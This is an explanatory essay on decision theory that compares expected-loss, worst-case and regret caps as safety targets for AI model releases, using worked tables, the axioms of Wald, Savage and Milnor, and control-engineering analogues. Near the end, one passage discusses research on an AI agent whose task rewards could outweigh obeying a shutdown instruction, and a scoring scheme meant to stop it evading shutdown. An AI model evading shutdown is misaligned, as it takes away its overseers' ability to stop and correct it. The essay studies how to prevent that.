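# Regret Bounds, Worst-Case Limits and Expected Harm as Safety Targets for AI

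## What are the three ways to write a safety target?

A safety target is a limit that people must show an action meets before they take it. Regulators apply such limits to nuclear reactors, aircraft, railways and medicines. The companies that build the most capable AI models and the governments that oversee them now have to write their own. For each new model, someone must decide whether to release it, to whom and how fast, without knowing exactly what will happen once millions of people can use it.

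Such a target can put a numerical cap on the harm expected on average, the harm in the worst case under consideration, or regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best alternative would have. All three ideas come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Averaging over possible outcomes has roots in the 1700s. The statistician Abraham Wald made the worst case central to a general theory of statistics he developed between 1939 and 1950. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, set out the version now called regret, as Giocoli recounts in *From Wald to Savage* (2011).

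### Actions, states and losses

The three targets cap different quantities but share the same set-up. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe a decision maker who has a set of available actions and a list of states of the world, one of which is the true one. A state is one complete way the unknown facts could be. For example, a model's safeguards might hold against people who try to misuse it in one state and fail in another. The decision maker does not know which state is true but can score every pairing of an action with a state.

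Dominitz and Manski score welfare, where more is better. For safety, it is easier to score loss, where less is better. Anderson and Zachary (2022) similarly score costs in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, because they are interested in infrastructure such as power generation. L(a, s) is the loss from action a in state s.

Harm is the damage an action causes. Loss, written L(a, s), also includes the benefits the action forgoes. If a developer holds back a diagnostic tool for a year, the tool hurts nobody, but patients miss its benefits for that year. It therefore matters a good deal whether a target caps loss or only harm, because a cap on harm alone leaves out those missed benefits.

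The list of states may be incomplete. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes it as a list of "known unknowns". It leaves out any possibility that nobody has thought of, so "the worst case" means only the worst case on the list.

Nearly all decision theorists agree that, before any weighing begins, an action should be discarded if some other action does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. Choosing among the remaining actions is harder, because any two of them either tie in every state or each beat the other in at least one.

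### The formulas

Let p(s) be the probability of state s. Then:

- Expected loss of a = Σₛ p(s) · L(a, s)
- Worst-case loss of a = maxₛ L(a, s)
- Regret of a in state s = L(a, s) − min_b L(b, s), where b runs over all available actions
- Maximum regret of a = maxₛ [L(a, s) − min_b L(b, s)]

Each quantity gives a rule for choosing the action that minimises it. Minimising worst-case loss is called minimax (or maximin, when the scores are welfare), and minimising maximum regret is called minimax regret. Manski remarks that people sometimes confuse the two, although they agree only in special cases. Minimax is based on how bad things can get, while minimax regret is based on how far an action falls short of what was achievable in the same state, which Dominitz and Manski call its "maximum distance from optimality across states". They add that nothing in decision theory makes any of the three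 criteria more intelligent than the others.

The formulas also require different information. Expected loss requires a probability for every state, while worst-case loss and maximum regret require none. Maximum regret does require the loss of the best alternative in each state, which the formula subtracts from the loss of the proposed action.

Worst-case loss can be expressed in terms of probability. Suppose the decision maker rules out no distribution over the states and finds the one that maximizes an action's expected loss. That distribution puts all its weight on the action's worst state, so the highest expected loss equals the worst-case loss. Anderson and Zachary use this fact to treat minimax as one end of a range, with a single trusted distribution at the other end and restricted sets of distributions in between.

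### A release decision in numbers

For example, a developer with a finished model could withhold it, release it in stages to a growing number of users, or release it fully at once. There are two possible states, one benign and one severe. The units are arbitrary.

| Action | Loss, benign | Loss, severe | Worst-case loss | Regret, benign | Regret, severe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
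| Withhold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Staged release | 4 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The regret columns show each option's loss minus the lowest loss in that state, which is 0 in the benign state (full release) and 10 in the severe state (withholding).

The developer withholds under the worst-case rule, since a worst-case loss of 10 is lower than 15 or 100, but stages the release under minimax regret, since a maximum regret of 5 is lower than 10 or 90.

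Expected loss depends on the probability p of the severe state. It is 10 for withholding whatever p is, 4(1 − p) + 15p = 4 + 11p for staged release, and 100p for full release. Full release has the lowest expected loss when p is below 4/89, or about 4.5%, and withholding has the lowest when p is above 6/11, or about 55%. Staged release is best between those points. So a developer who puts the severe state at 3% should choose full release and one who puts it at 6% should choose staged release, even if they agree on every loss in the table.

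Staged release is not the best action in either state, but it does well under minimax regret because it is never far from the best. Manski gives a clearer example of the same effect. A planner must choose between treatments A and B, and knows only a lower and an upper bound on how well each works. Maximin picks the treatment with the higher lower bound. Minimax regret also uses the upper bounds, and picks the treatment with the higher midpoint. Suppose A cures between 40% and 50% of patients and B between 30% and 80%. Maximin then picks A and minimax regret picks B. If the planner can split the population, maximin still gives everyone A, while minimax regret gives B to two thirds of the patients and A to the rest. With that split, the cure rate can fall short of the better treatment's by at most about 13 percentage points, compared with 20 if everyone gets B.

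Manski shows that when a test decides between two options, its regret in a given state is the probability that it leads to the wrong option times the loss from that error. Suppose a developer doesn't stage the release, but releases a model fully if it passes a safety test and withholds it if it fails. Compared with the right choice, withholding a benign model loses 10 and releasing a severe one loses 90. If the test fails 20% of benign models and passes 5% of severe ones, regret is 2 in the benign state and 4.5 in the severe state. The maximum regret of 4.5 is slightly lower than that of staging the release without a test.

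### Rules and targets

So far the formulas have served as decision rules, which compare the available actions and return one of them (or a tie). A safety target instead sets a cap, and each action passes or fails. Several actions may pass, or none may. The person who applies a target need not want the best action, only an acceptable one, and whoever proposes an action must show that it stays under the cap.

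Each formula turns into a target by adding a number c:

- Expected-loss target: Σₛ p(s) · L(a, s) ≤ c
- Worst-case target: maxₛ L(a, s) ≤ c
- Regret target: maxₛ [L(a, s) − min_b L(b, s)] ≤ c

The table below shows which actions in the example pass at two values of the cap. For expected loss, the result also depends on p, so the table includes two values of p.

| Target | Cap of 12 | Cap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
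| Expected loss, p = 2% | All three | Staged, full |
| Expected loss, p = 20% | Withhold, staged | Staged |
| Worst-case loss | Withhold | None |
| Maximum regret | Withhold, staged | Staged |

A worst-case cap of 8 rules out every action, including withholding, which forgoes benefits of 10. The lowest worst-case cap that any action can meet is 10, and the minimax rule selects the action that meets it. Likewise, the lowest feasible regret cap is 5, and only staged release meets it.

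The regret target at a cap of 8 rules out withholding as well as full release. A developer who withholds in the benign state gives up 10 units of benefit, and the target counts forgone benefits as losses, so it treats this the same as 10 units of damage.

A cap on expected loss can allow an option with a large worst-case loss. At p = 2%, full release has an expected loss of only 2, which passes a cap of 8, although its loss in the severe state is 100. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on how much one trusts the 2% estimate.

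A regret target also requires a choice of benchmark. The standard definition compares an action with the best one available in each state, but Anderson and Zachary allow other benchmarks, such as the average or median result of all the available actions. Changing the benchmark can change the minimax choice even when the model and its risks stay the same. If the benchmark is withholding, with its loss of 10 in both states, then staged release scores −6 and 5, full release scores −10 and 90, and withholding scores 0 in both. The largest scores are 5, 90 and 0, so the minimax choice moves from staged release to withholding.

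### Regret over one decision and over many

Machine learning researchers use "regret" for something related but different. In online learning, an algorithm makes a long series of choices and sees the results as it goes. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea to James Hannan, who in 1957 extended Savage's definition from one game to a sequence of games. Over T rounds, with action aₜ and state sₜ in round t, cumulative regret is

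Σₜ L(aₜ, sₜ) − min_b Σₜ L(b, sₜ).

The benchmark is the best single action in hindsight, held fixed for all T rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, divides total regret by T and calls an algorithm's regret "vanishing" if this average goes to zero as T grows, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

A developer can have low cumulative regret and still make a terrible individual decision. If the developer faces the release choice a thousand times and the severe state occurs once, releasing fully every time gives a total loss of 100, compared with 4,011 for staging every release and 10,000 for withholding every time. Full release is therefore the best fixed policy in hindsight, so a developer who followed it has zero cumulative regret, despite a regret of 90 in the one severe round.

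The arithmetic also assumes, as Hartline states for the classical model, that an action affects the payoff only in its own round. This holds for a thousand independent releases but not for a release that does permanent damage, because later rounds then start from a worse position or never take place. A guarantee about the long-run average is not enough for a decision about one model, where the relevant quantity is regret at that decision.

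### Expected regret ranks actions as expected loss does

One might hope to combine the approaches by averaging regret over the states instead of taking its maximum. As a rule for choosing, this adds nothing. Write L*(s) for the smallest loss available in state s. Then

Σₛ p(s) · [L(a, s) − L*(s)] = Σₛ p(s) · L(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) · L*(s).

The last sum does not contain *a*, so it is the same for every action, and subtracting it cannot change how the actions rank. Anderson and Zachary therefore treat minimising expected regret and minimising expected cost as equivalent. The same argument works for any benchmark whose loss in each state does not depend on the action being evaluated.

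In the example, the constant is 10p because the lowest available loss is 0 in the benign state and 10 in the severe one. The expected regrets are 10 − 10p for withholding, 4 + p for staged release and 90p for full release. Staged release has the same expected regret as full release at p = 4/89 and the same as withholding at p = 6/11. The expected losses are equal at the same points.

Expected regret and expected loss always agree about which action is best, but capping one is different from capping the other. Capping expected regret at c is the same as capping expected loss at c + 10p, because even the best response to the severe state has a loss of 10. The permitted loss therefore grows as the severe state becomes more likely. If p is 50% and the cap is 8, the three actions have expected losses of 10, 9.5 and 50, so they all fail an expected-loss target. Their expected regrets are 5, 4.5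 and 45, so withholding and staged release both pass an expected-regret target. A cap on expected regret is thus no substitute for an absolute ceiling on expected loss.

No such equivalence holds for the maximum. The amount subtracted differs from state to state, and these amounts combine into a single constant under an average but not under a maximum. This is why minimax and minimax regret give different results in the table.

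### When only harm counts, regret is harm

Many safety targets leave benefits out altogether and cap harm. Suppose also that in every state some available action causes no harm. Write H(a, s) for harm. The regret of an action is then

H(a, s) − min_b H(b, s) = H(a, s) − 0 = H(a, s).

Regret equals harm in every state, so a cap on maximum regret is the same as a cap on worst-case harm.

The release example shows this once the losses are split into forgone benefits and harm. Withholding forgoes 10 in benefits in either state and harms nobody. Staged release forgoes 4, and causes 11 in harm if the state is severe. Full release forgoes nothing, and causes 100 in harm if the state is severe. These parts add up to the losses in the table. Without the forgone benefits, the losses are zero for all three actions in the benign state, and 0, 11 and 100 in the severe state. Those are also the regrets.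 Minimax regret, which recommended staged release when benefits were counted, now recommends withholding, as does minimax. Minimising expected harm gives the same advice for any p above zero. When only harm is counted, no rule favours releasing anything that might do damage, and only a target with a cap above zero can permit a release.

This equivalence has caused confusion from the start. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a common convention in statistics under which a correct decision incurs no loss. Such a loss function measures how far a decision was from the right one, whereas a utility function uses a more absolute scale, on which some states are better than others whatever one does. Wald used the statistician's convention. According to Giocoli, Savage complained that Wald had not distinguished this loss from negative income, and pointed out that the two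 are equal only if the best attainable income is zero. When it is not zero, Savage thought minimax on negative income was "ultra-pessimistic" and saw no serious justification for it. Savage himself called regret "loss" because, Orabona notes, he found the word "regret" too "charged with emotion", so readers of the older literature have to check which quantity an author means.

Regret is therefore a distinct target in two situations: when forgone benefits count, as in the original table, and when some harm will occur whatever the decision maker does. For the second, Anderson and Zachary give the example of a planner deciding how much electricity generation to build. In one possible future, Britain heats its homes with hydrogen, and the new pipes and boilers are expensive whatever the planner builds. A worst-case rule on total cost would let that irrelevant expense drive the decision. The expense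 cancels out of regret because it is part of the loss from every action, including the best one.

The same thing can happen with AI. The example could include a third state, in which this developer's model is safe but another company's model causes 300 in harm whatever the developer does. No action would then meet a worst-case cap of 12 on harm, because every action comes with the 300. A regret cap of 12 would still allow withholding and staged release, because it applies only to the harm that the developer's choice adds. Regulators call this added harm marginal risk, as opposed to absolute risk, which includes the 300.

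With forgone benefits included again, the losses in the third state are 310 for withholding the model, 304 for staged release and 300 for full release. These are now the worst cases, so a developer following the worst-case rule switches from withholding the model to releasing it fully, even though full release would lose 100 in the severe state. The regrets in the third state are 10, 4 and 0, so the maximum regrets stay at 10, 5 and 90, and minimax regret still leads to a staged release.

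## What speaks for and against each rule in principle?

Some decision theorists defend the three rules by looking at how people fare when they follow them. Others state general requirements (axioms) that any sensible rule should meet, and prove which rules meet them. No rule meets all of the axioms, so anyone who adopts a rule also decides which axioms to give up.

### What each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compares the rules by their axioms. In these games a person picks an action and nature picks the state, with nobody knowing how nature chooses. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate Milnor's axioms and extend his results.

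The worst-case rule and minimax regret share most of their axioms. Both rank all the actions on a menu without cycles, and both rank an action above another that does worse in every state. Relabelling the states changes neither ranking (symmetry), as one would expect for someone with no idea which state is likelier. Splitting a state into two with identical outcomes also changes neither ranking.

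Two further axioms separate the worst-case rule from minimax regret. One, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding an action to the menu not change how the others rank. The worst-case rule satisfies it, because the worst loss from staged release does not depend on what else the developer could have done. Minimax regret violates it, because a new action can lower the best achievable loss in some state, which raises the regret of every other action in that state and can change their ranking.

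The other axiom requires that unavoidable harm not affect the choice. Minimax regret satisfies it because such harm cancels out when regret is calculated. The worst-case rule violates it, since the possibility of 300 in unavoidable harm from another company's model switched the rule's choice from withholding to full release. The worst-case rule satisfies only a weaker version, which covers unavoidable harm that is the same in every state.

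Puppe and Schlag prove that, among rules that satisfy the shared axioms, only the worst-case rule also satisfies the menu axiom and the weak version of the cost axiom, and only minimax regret also satisfies the full cost axiom and a weaker menu axiom. Under the weaker menu axiom, adding an action can change the existing ranking only if the new action is the sole best one in some state.

Expected loss satisfies the full versions of both, but when the probabilities are unknown, its recommendation can depend on how the states are divided. Someone with no idea which of the two states is more likely might give them equal probability. Staged release is then best, with an expected loss of 9.5 against 10 for withholding. Suppose a colleague divides the severe state in two, one where criminals get past the safeguards and one where only governments do, and again gives every state equal probability.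 The severe states now have a combined probability of two thirds, which raises the expected loss of staged release to 11.3 and makes withholding best, even though nobody has learned anything about the model.

| Axiom | Worst-case loss | Maximum regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling or splitting states changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding an action does not reorder the others | Yes | No | Yes |
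| A cost that no action avoids changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |

Symmetry, the condition in the first row, is attractive only to someone who has no evidence about how likely each state is. A developer with evidence that the severe state is unlikely should want to use that evidence, and symmetry rules this out.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) bases the best-known case for minimising expected loss on seven postulates about preferences. The most important is the sure-thing principle: if two actions have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them should depend only on the other states. Someone whose preferences fit all seven postulates acts as if they were minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. Savage called these probabilities personal because two reasonable people can have different ones.

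The worst-case rule breaks the sure-thing principle. In the earlier example of the other company's model, if only harm counts, all three actions have a worst case of 300, so the rule treats full release as no worse than withholding. Yet full release does 100 more harm in the severe state and no less harm in any other.

### Ignoring how likely the states are

Wald offered little argument for the worst-case rule. According to Savage, he said simply that it might appeal to some people. The rule makes most sense when a real opponent picks the state of the world. People who want to misuse a model look for the one attack that works, so its developer has good reason to prepare for that attack. That reason doesn't extend to hidden flaws in the model, because no opponent decides whether they exist.

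Savage considered the rule of minimising the worst loss "utterly untenable for statistics", and explained why with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing the ladder away and buying another means a loss of 1. Using it means a loss of 10 from injuries if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Someone who follows the rule will replace the ladder whatever tests show, because replacing it limits the loss to 1, whereas any plan to use it after a favourable test carries some chance of losing 10.

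The same problem arises with a release test. Suppose the developer averages over the test's random results, as Wald's theory does, and takes the maximum only over states. If the test passes a severe model with probability m, the expected loss in the severe state is 10 + 90m. Withholding without a test loses 10, so a developer who follows the worst-case rule should skip the test and withhold unless m is zero. Minimax regret can favor testing, since the imperfect test described earlier had a lower maximum regret than any of the three actions without a test. A worst-case *cap* is also less rigid than the worst-case rule. For example, a cap of 12 permits a test-based release if m is at most about 2.2%.

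The worst-case rule can also ignore whole states. Puppe and Schlag compare an action that yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one with another that yields 1 and 10. The rule picks the second action, however large the first action's payoff in the good state is. They also show that if every possible payoff in the bad state is below every possible payoff in the good one, Milnor's axioms no longer single out the worst-case rule, because a rule that ignores the bad state also satisfies them. This weakens the axiomatic case for worst-case thinking about catastrophes, where people often assume that any outcome with the disaster is worse than any outcome without it.

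Minimax regret also ignores how likely each outcome is. In the 1950s, Savage imagined being offered an even bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to accept would minimise maximum regret, but almost anyone at the time would have considered betting against obsolescence a sound investment.

A second example is estimating a proportion from a sample, with squared error as the loss. With 100,000 observations, the estimate that minimises maximum regret improves on the ordinary sample proportion by at most about 0.6%, and only when the true proportion is within about 0.04 of one half. Elsewhere the ordinary estimate is better, often by much more than 0.6%. Savage accepted this as a valid objection and concluded that the rule is "at best a rule of thumb".

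Under a worst-case limit or a regret bound, a far-fetched state counts in full once it is listed, so whoever writes the list has a lot of influence. But under expected loss, a state with a probability of one in a million and a loss of 300 adds only 0.0003.

Savage still thought minimax regret defensible when the largest regret is small. If a colleague urges full release because a trusted source considers the model safe, the developer can reply that staged release is never more than 5 worse than the best choice, while full release could be 90 worse, and that their own sense of the odds is too vague to justify that risk. Savage thought this kind of reply was often possible because cheap observations can reduce the largest regret even when a lot is at stake. The defence therefore depends on good tests. By 1971, in the preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded"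 devices of statistics.

### Ambiguity aversion

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who have some idea of the probabilities but cannot settle on one set of them. The decision maker keeps a set C of probability distributions and chooses the action that solves

minₐ max_{p in C} Σₛ p(s) · L(a, s).

A developer can also consider a set of probability distributions and choose the option whose highest expected loss across the set is lowest. This rule is the same as minimizing expected loss when the set contains one distribution, and the same as the worst-case rule when it contains every distribution. If the severe state could have any probability from 2% to 20%, the highest expected losses are 10 for withholding, 6.2 for staged release and 20 for full release, so the developer chooses staged release. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms that include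 the weak version of the cost axiom.

Their rule accounts for a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that black is more likely. These people seem to dislike unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. Stoye (2012), in *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity*, credits minimax models with motivating much of the research on it.

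Savage's followers consider ambiguity aversion an error because it violates the sure-thing principle. Within each pair of bets, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet one takes, so it should not influence the choice. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler replied in 2009 that a prior (the probabilities one starts with) is arbitrary when one has no information, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. Their abstract is quoted in *All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019).

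But a set of priors can make learning difficult. If C includes a distribution that gives the severe state a probability of 1, no test result will change that probability, and the distribution will continue to determine the maximum. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, address this by weighting each distribution, so that those that fit the evidence badly come to count less.

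Ambiguity aversion is easier to defend in a regulator than in a gambler because it can give developers a reason to measure better. If the regulator judges a model by its highest expected loss over C, a developer who has measured little will have a wide C and therefore a high loss figure. Better measurement narrows C, which can lower that figure.

### A fourth action on the menu

Minimax regret's best-known defect is that its choice between two options can change when a third becomes available. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and pay for a crash programme to protect other people's systems from misuse. If the model is benign, most of the money goes to waste and the loss is 40. If it is severe, and others are about to build similar models, the defences prevent enough harm to offset nearly all of their cost, and the loss is 2.

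| Action | Loss, benign | Loss, severe | Regret, benign | Regret, severe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Staged release | 4 | 15 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Nobody who follows minimax regret or the worst-case rule would choose the crash programme, and someone minimising expected loss would choose it only if the severe state were more than about 79% likely. But adding it to the options lowers the smallest possible loss in the severe state from 10 to 2, which raises the severe-state regret of the other three actions by 8. The maximum regret of staged release rises from 5 to 13, while that of withholding stays at 10 because its largest regret is in the benign state. The minimax-regret choice so moves from staged release to withholding, even though staged release still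 loses 6 less than withholding in the benign state and 5 more in the severe one.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection in the 1950s. Savage compared choosing by minimax regret to telling a butcher that, since there are geese, you will have a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. Binmore (2015) says in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* that the objection makes minimax regret "a non-starter for a theory of rational decision".

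The defect is more serious in a safety target than in a private decision, because the person who writes the menu may want a particular result. Under a regret cap of 12, staged release passes with three actions on the menu and fails with four, so a regulator could block it by adding the crash programme. A developer could get full release passed by listing only full release today and full release next week. Both go equally badly in the severe state, so neither has much regret. An action alone on the menu has no regret. Expected loss and worst-case loss cannot be manipulated this way, because an action's score under either rule does not depend on the alternatives.

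One reply in defence of regret is that, under the weaker menu axiom, an extra action can change the ranking only if it is the sole best action in some state. Anyone who adds such an action is therefore claiming that somebody could do better in that state, and others can check the claim. If the crash programme would actually lose 12 in the severe state, for example, adding it would not change the ranking.

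Savage replied that nobody had claimed the rule finds the best action. It is for situations where people cannot say what "best" means because their probabilities are too vague. Anyone who insists on a consistent ranking and accepts the sure-thing principle in effect has personal probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses the same connection in reverse, treating violations of the menu axiom as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity.

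Savage also found the behaviour less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available. In his group version, the members' opinions take the place of states, and the group picks the action that minimises the largest regret any member expects. Suppose one expert puts the severe state at 3% and another at 60%. The regrets of withholding, staged release and full release are then 7, 1.3 and 0 for the first expert, and 0, 0.6 and 50 for the second. Staged release is the natural compromise because neither expert thinks it a serious mistake. Savage admitted that the method is "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or fifty do. He also admitted that members might misstate their opinions to get their way.

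A fixed benchmark removes the problem for a target, which none of these replies does. If a regulator permanently sets the benchmark at 0 in the benign state and 10 in the severe one, staged release still has a maximum regret of 5 after the crash programme becomes an option. The dispute is then about what the benchmark should be.

### Where the probabilities come from

Manski's main argument for minimax regret is that minimising expected loss requires probabilities people do not have. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. A full probability distribution over the states is a strong assumption, and he criticises researchers who base exact predictions on such assumptions for "incredible certitude". Climate scientists, for example, have several dozen models and no agreed way to rank them, yet they usually combine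 the results into one forecast. Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio instead treated each credible model as possibly true and used minimax regret to choose a climate policy.

Dominitz and Manski find the same fault in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of machine intelligence. The definition measures an agent by its average performance over all the environments it might face, treating simpler environments as more probable. It has the form of an expected-loss rule, so its results depend on this prior, and Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more probable.

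These arguments support any rule that works without a prior. Manski favours regret over the worst case because regret measures how much a lack of knowledge harms the decision, and takes account of errors in both directions. Medical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better, regardless of how much worse off each mistake would leave patients. Minimax regret weighs each error by that loss. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) adds that the worst-case rule is often uninformative, because every policy can turn out equally bad in its worst case.

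Bayesians, who hold that people should act on probabilities and update them with evidence, reply that minimax regret also has a hidden prior. Wald himself proved that, under broad conditions, for any decision rule there is another that minimises expected loss under some prior and does at least as well in every state. Anyone who discards dominated actions therefore loses nothing by using probabilities. Savage came to think that studying which actions to discard leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

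Suppose the developer in the release example has the original three actions and may choose among them at random, as the theory usually allows. Maximum regret is then smallest, at about 4.5, if the developer withholds with probability 1/11 and stages the release with probability 10/11. This mixture also minimises expected loss if the severe state has a probability of 6/11, at which withholding and staged release tie, so the developer in effect acts as though the severe state were about 55% likely. Statisticians call this hidden prior the least favourable prior, because it makes the expected regret of even the best action as large as possible. Guggenberger and Huang use this connection between regret and priors to compute regret rules, by pitting a policymaker who applies Bayes' rule against an imaginary opponent who chooses the states.

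The hidden prior depends on the stakes rather than the evidence. If withholding caused a loss of 20 in both states instead of 10, and nothing else changed, the least favourable probability of the severe state would fall from 55% to about 4.5%. But a greater loss from delay is no reason to change a belief about whether safeguards work.

Manski answers that such a probability is a mathematical construct, not a belief. Theorists derive it by working backwards from choices, and it need not correspond to anything real. This is a fair answer when we have no evidence about the states, but a weaker one when we do. A developer whose tests indicate a 3% probability of the severe state would waste that evidence by acting as if the probability were 55%. But if credible estimates run from 5% to 50%, staged release has the lowest expected loss throughout that range, so the dispute makes no practical difference.

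### States that nobody has listed

All three formulas use a list of states, so a state missing from the list doesn't affect their results. Suppose nobody has anticipated that early users in a staged release can copy the model, and in one unlisted state this leads to a loss of 500. The developer would still calculate a worst-case loss of 15 for staged release, a maximum regret of 5 and, if the severe state has a probability of 20%, an expected loss of 6.2. All three figures would be far too low, even with no error in the arithmetic.

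Adding a state called "something else" does little to help, because each formula then requires a loss for every action in that state, and people who cannot describe the state have no basis for choosing one. If they enter the same enormous loss for every action, all the actions have the same worst case and the worst-case rule cannot rank them. A small loss, on the other hand, assumes that whatever they failed to foresee would do little harm.

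Making the list of possible states as long as possible also has drawbacks. Dominitz and Manski note that a decision maker whose list is too short may discard an action as dominated when it would have been the best one in a missing state, while one whose list is too long keeps actions that available knowledge would rule out. They regard a realistic list as a large part of what intelligence means in decision theory, but concede that nobody has a precise account of "realistic". Probabilities cannot settle which states to list. They must add up to 1, so adding a new state makes the old ones less probable, even without evidence against them.

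Any target therefore needs a separate argument that the list is good enough, and that argument is the same whichever quantity the target caps.

### Catastrophic losses

Even when a catastrophe is on the list of states, both rules can fail to reflect how large it is. Suppose the severe state brings disaster as soon as anyone uses the model, so that staged and full release both lose M in it. Full release is then at least as good as staged release in both states, so the choice is between full release and withholding. The worst-case rule favours withholding if M is above 10, and minimax regret does so if M is above 20. Above 20, both rules give the same answer whether M is a thousand or a billion.

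Expected loss does distinguish them, but the choice is extremely sensitive to p, the probability of the severe state. Full release has the lower expected loss if pM is below 10. If M is 10 million, p must be below one in a million, and a developer can hardly tell whether p is that low for a new kind of model.

If losses have no upper limit, expected loss can fail to rank actions. Suppose an action has a 1/2 chance of losing 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If every action carries such a risk, including withholding (because other developers carry on), expected loss cannot rank them. Worst-case loss is also infinite for every action, so it cannot rank them either. Regret may still rank them if their losses differ by limited amounts in each state, because the loss they share cancels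 out. If the differences are unlimited too, maximum regret can also be infinite.

An upper limit on loss keeps expected harm finite. Savage's postulates imply such a limit, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1970. But someone has to choose a number for the worst possible outcome, and as losses approach that number, further damage hardly affects the decision.

Others would treat catastrophe as worse than any amount of ordinary harm. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply this idea to an AI agent that should shut down when a person tells it to. In ordinary utility theory, enough success at a task can outweigh disobeying the instruction. They prevent this by giving each action two scores, one for obeying the shutdown instruction and one for task performance. The second score matters only when actions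 tie on the first.

A strict ranking works well for shutdown, because an agent either evades the instruction or does not, and actions that respect it tie on the first score. Release decisions involve small probabilities of catastrophe, which rarely tie, so ordinary benefits would almost never affect the decision. If staged release has a one-in-a-trillion higher chance of catastrophe than withholding, the developer must withhold, however many lives the model would save.

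The obvious fix is to treat any probability of catastrophe below some threshold as zero and then compare ordinary losses. Savage objected to a similar proposal for neglecting small differences in income because the threshold is a personal choice and hard to define, and because the neglected amounts add up if people apply it repeatedly. A thousand independent releases, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, together carry a chance of about 9.5%, so a threshold for single releases also needs a limit on their combined risk.

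## How do control engineers guard against disturbances they cannot predict?

Engineers who design autopilots, helicopter controls and chemical reactors also choose whether to design for the average case, the worst case or regret. Unlike AI developers, they can often calculate all three and prove that a design stays under a limit.

### Designing for the average

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, makes a correction and measures again. An autopilot, for instance, reads an aircraft's pitch many times a second and moves the control surfaces to keep it level. Engineers call the aircraft the plant, and anything outside their control that pushes on it, such as a gust, a disturbance. The standard model is

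xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

where xₜ is the condition of the plant at time t (its pitch, speed and so on), uₜ is the correction and wₜ is the disturbance. The cost adds up squared deviations and squared corrections over time, because it is expensive both to stray off course and to work the controls hard. The choice of controller corresponds to the action in the release example, and the whole sequence of disturbances corresponds to the state of the world.

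The classic design, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, minimises expected cost. The designer assumes random disturbances and measurement errors with known statistics. A filter estimates the plant's condition from the measurements, and the controller bases its corrections on that estimate.

When a controller can measure the plant's condition exactly, this kind of design has a comfortable safety margin. The system stays stable, meaning that it settles down after a disturbance, even if the controls are half as strong as the model assumed, or many times stronger. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no such margin is guaranteed once the controller has to rely on a filter to estimate that condition.

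Doyle's proof is a counterexample with only two variables. Let q be the weight on deviations and σ the strength of the random disturbance. The system becomes unstable if the controls are stronger than modelled by more than the fraction

1 / [(2 + √(4 + q)) · (2 + √(4 + σ))].

This is never more than 1/16, or about 6%. If q and σ are both 10,000, it is about 0.01%. A controller can therefore minimize expected cost for the modelled plant but have an unlimited cost for a plant that differs from it by one part in ten thousand. A cap on expected cost would not reveal the problem, because the designer calculates that cost from the model.

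### Designing for the worst case

H-infinity control, which engineers developed in the 1980s, drops the assumptions about probability. Some disturbance can always be large enough to cause any given cost, so the largest cost has no limit. H-infinity control instead minimises the largest *ratio* of cost to disturbance energy:

max over w of [total cost / Σₜ wₜ²].

*Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) describes how engineers find the smallest ratio of cost to disturbance energy that a controller can guarantee. Engineers pick a number γ and run a matrix calculation that shows whether any controller can keep the cost below γ² times the disturbance's energy, whatever the disturbance. If one can, they try a smaller γ, and if not, a larger one.

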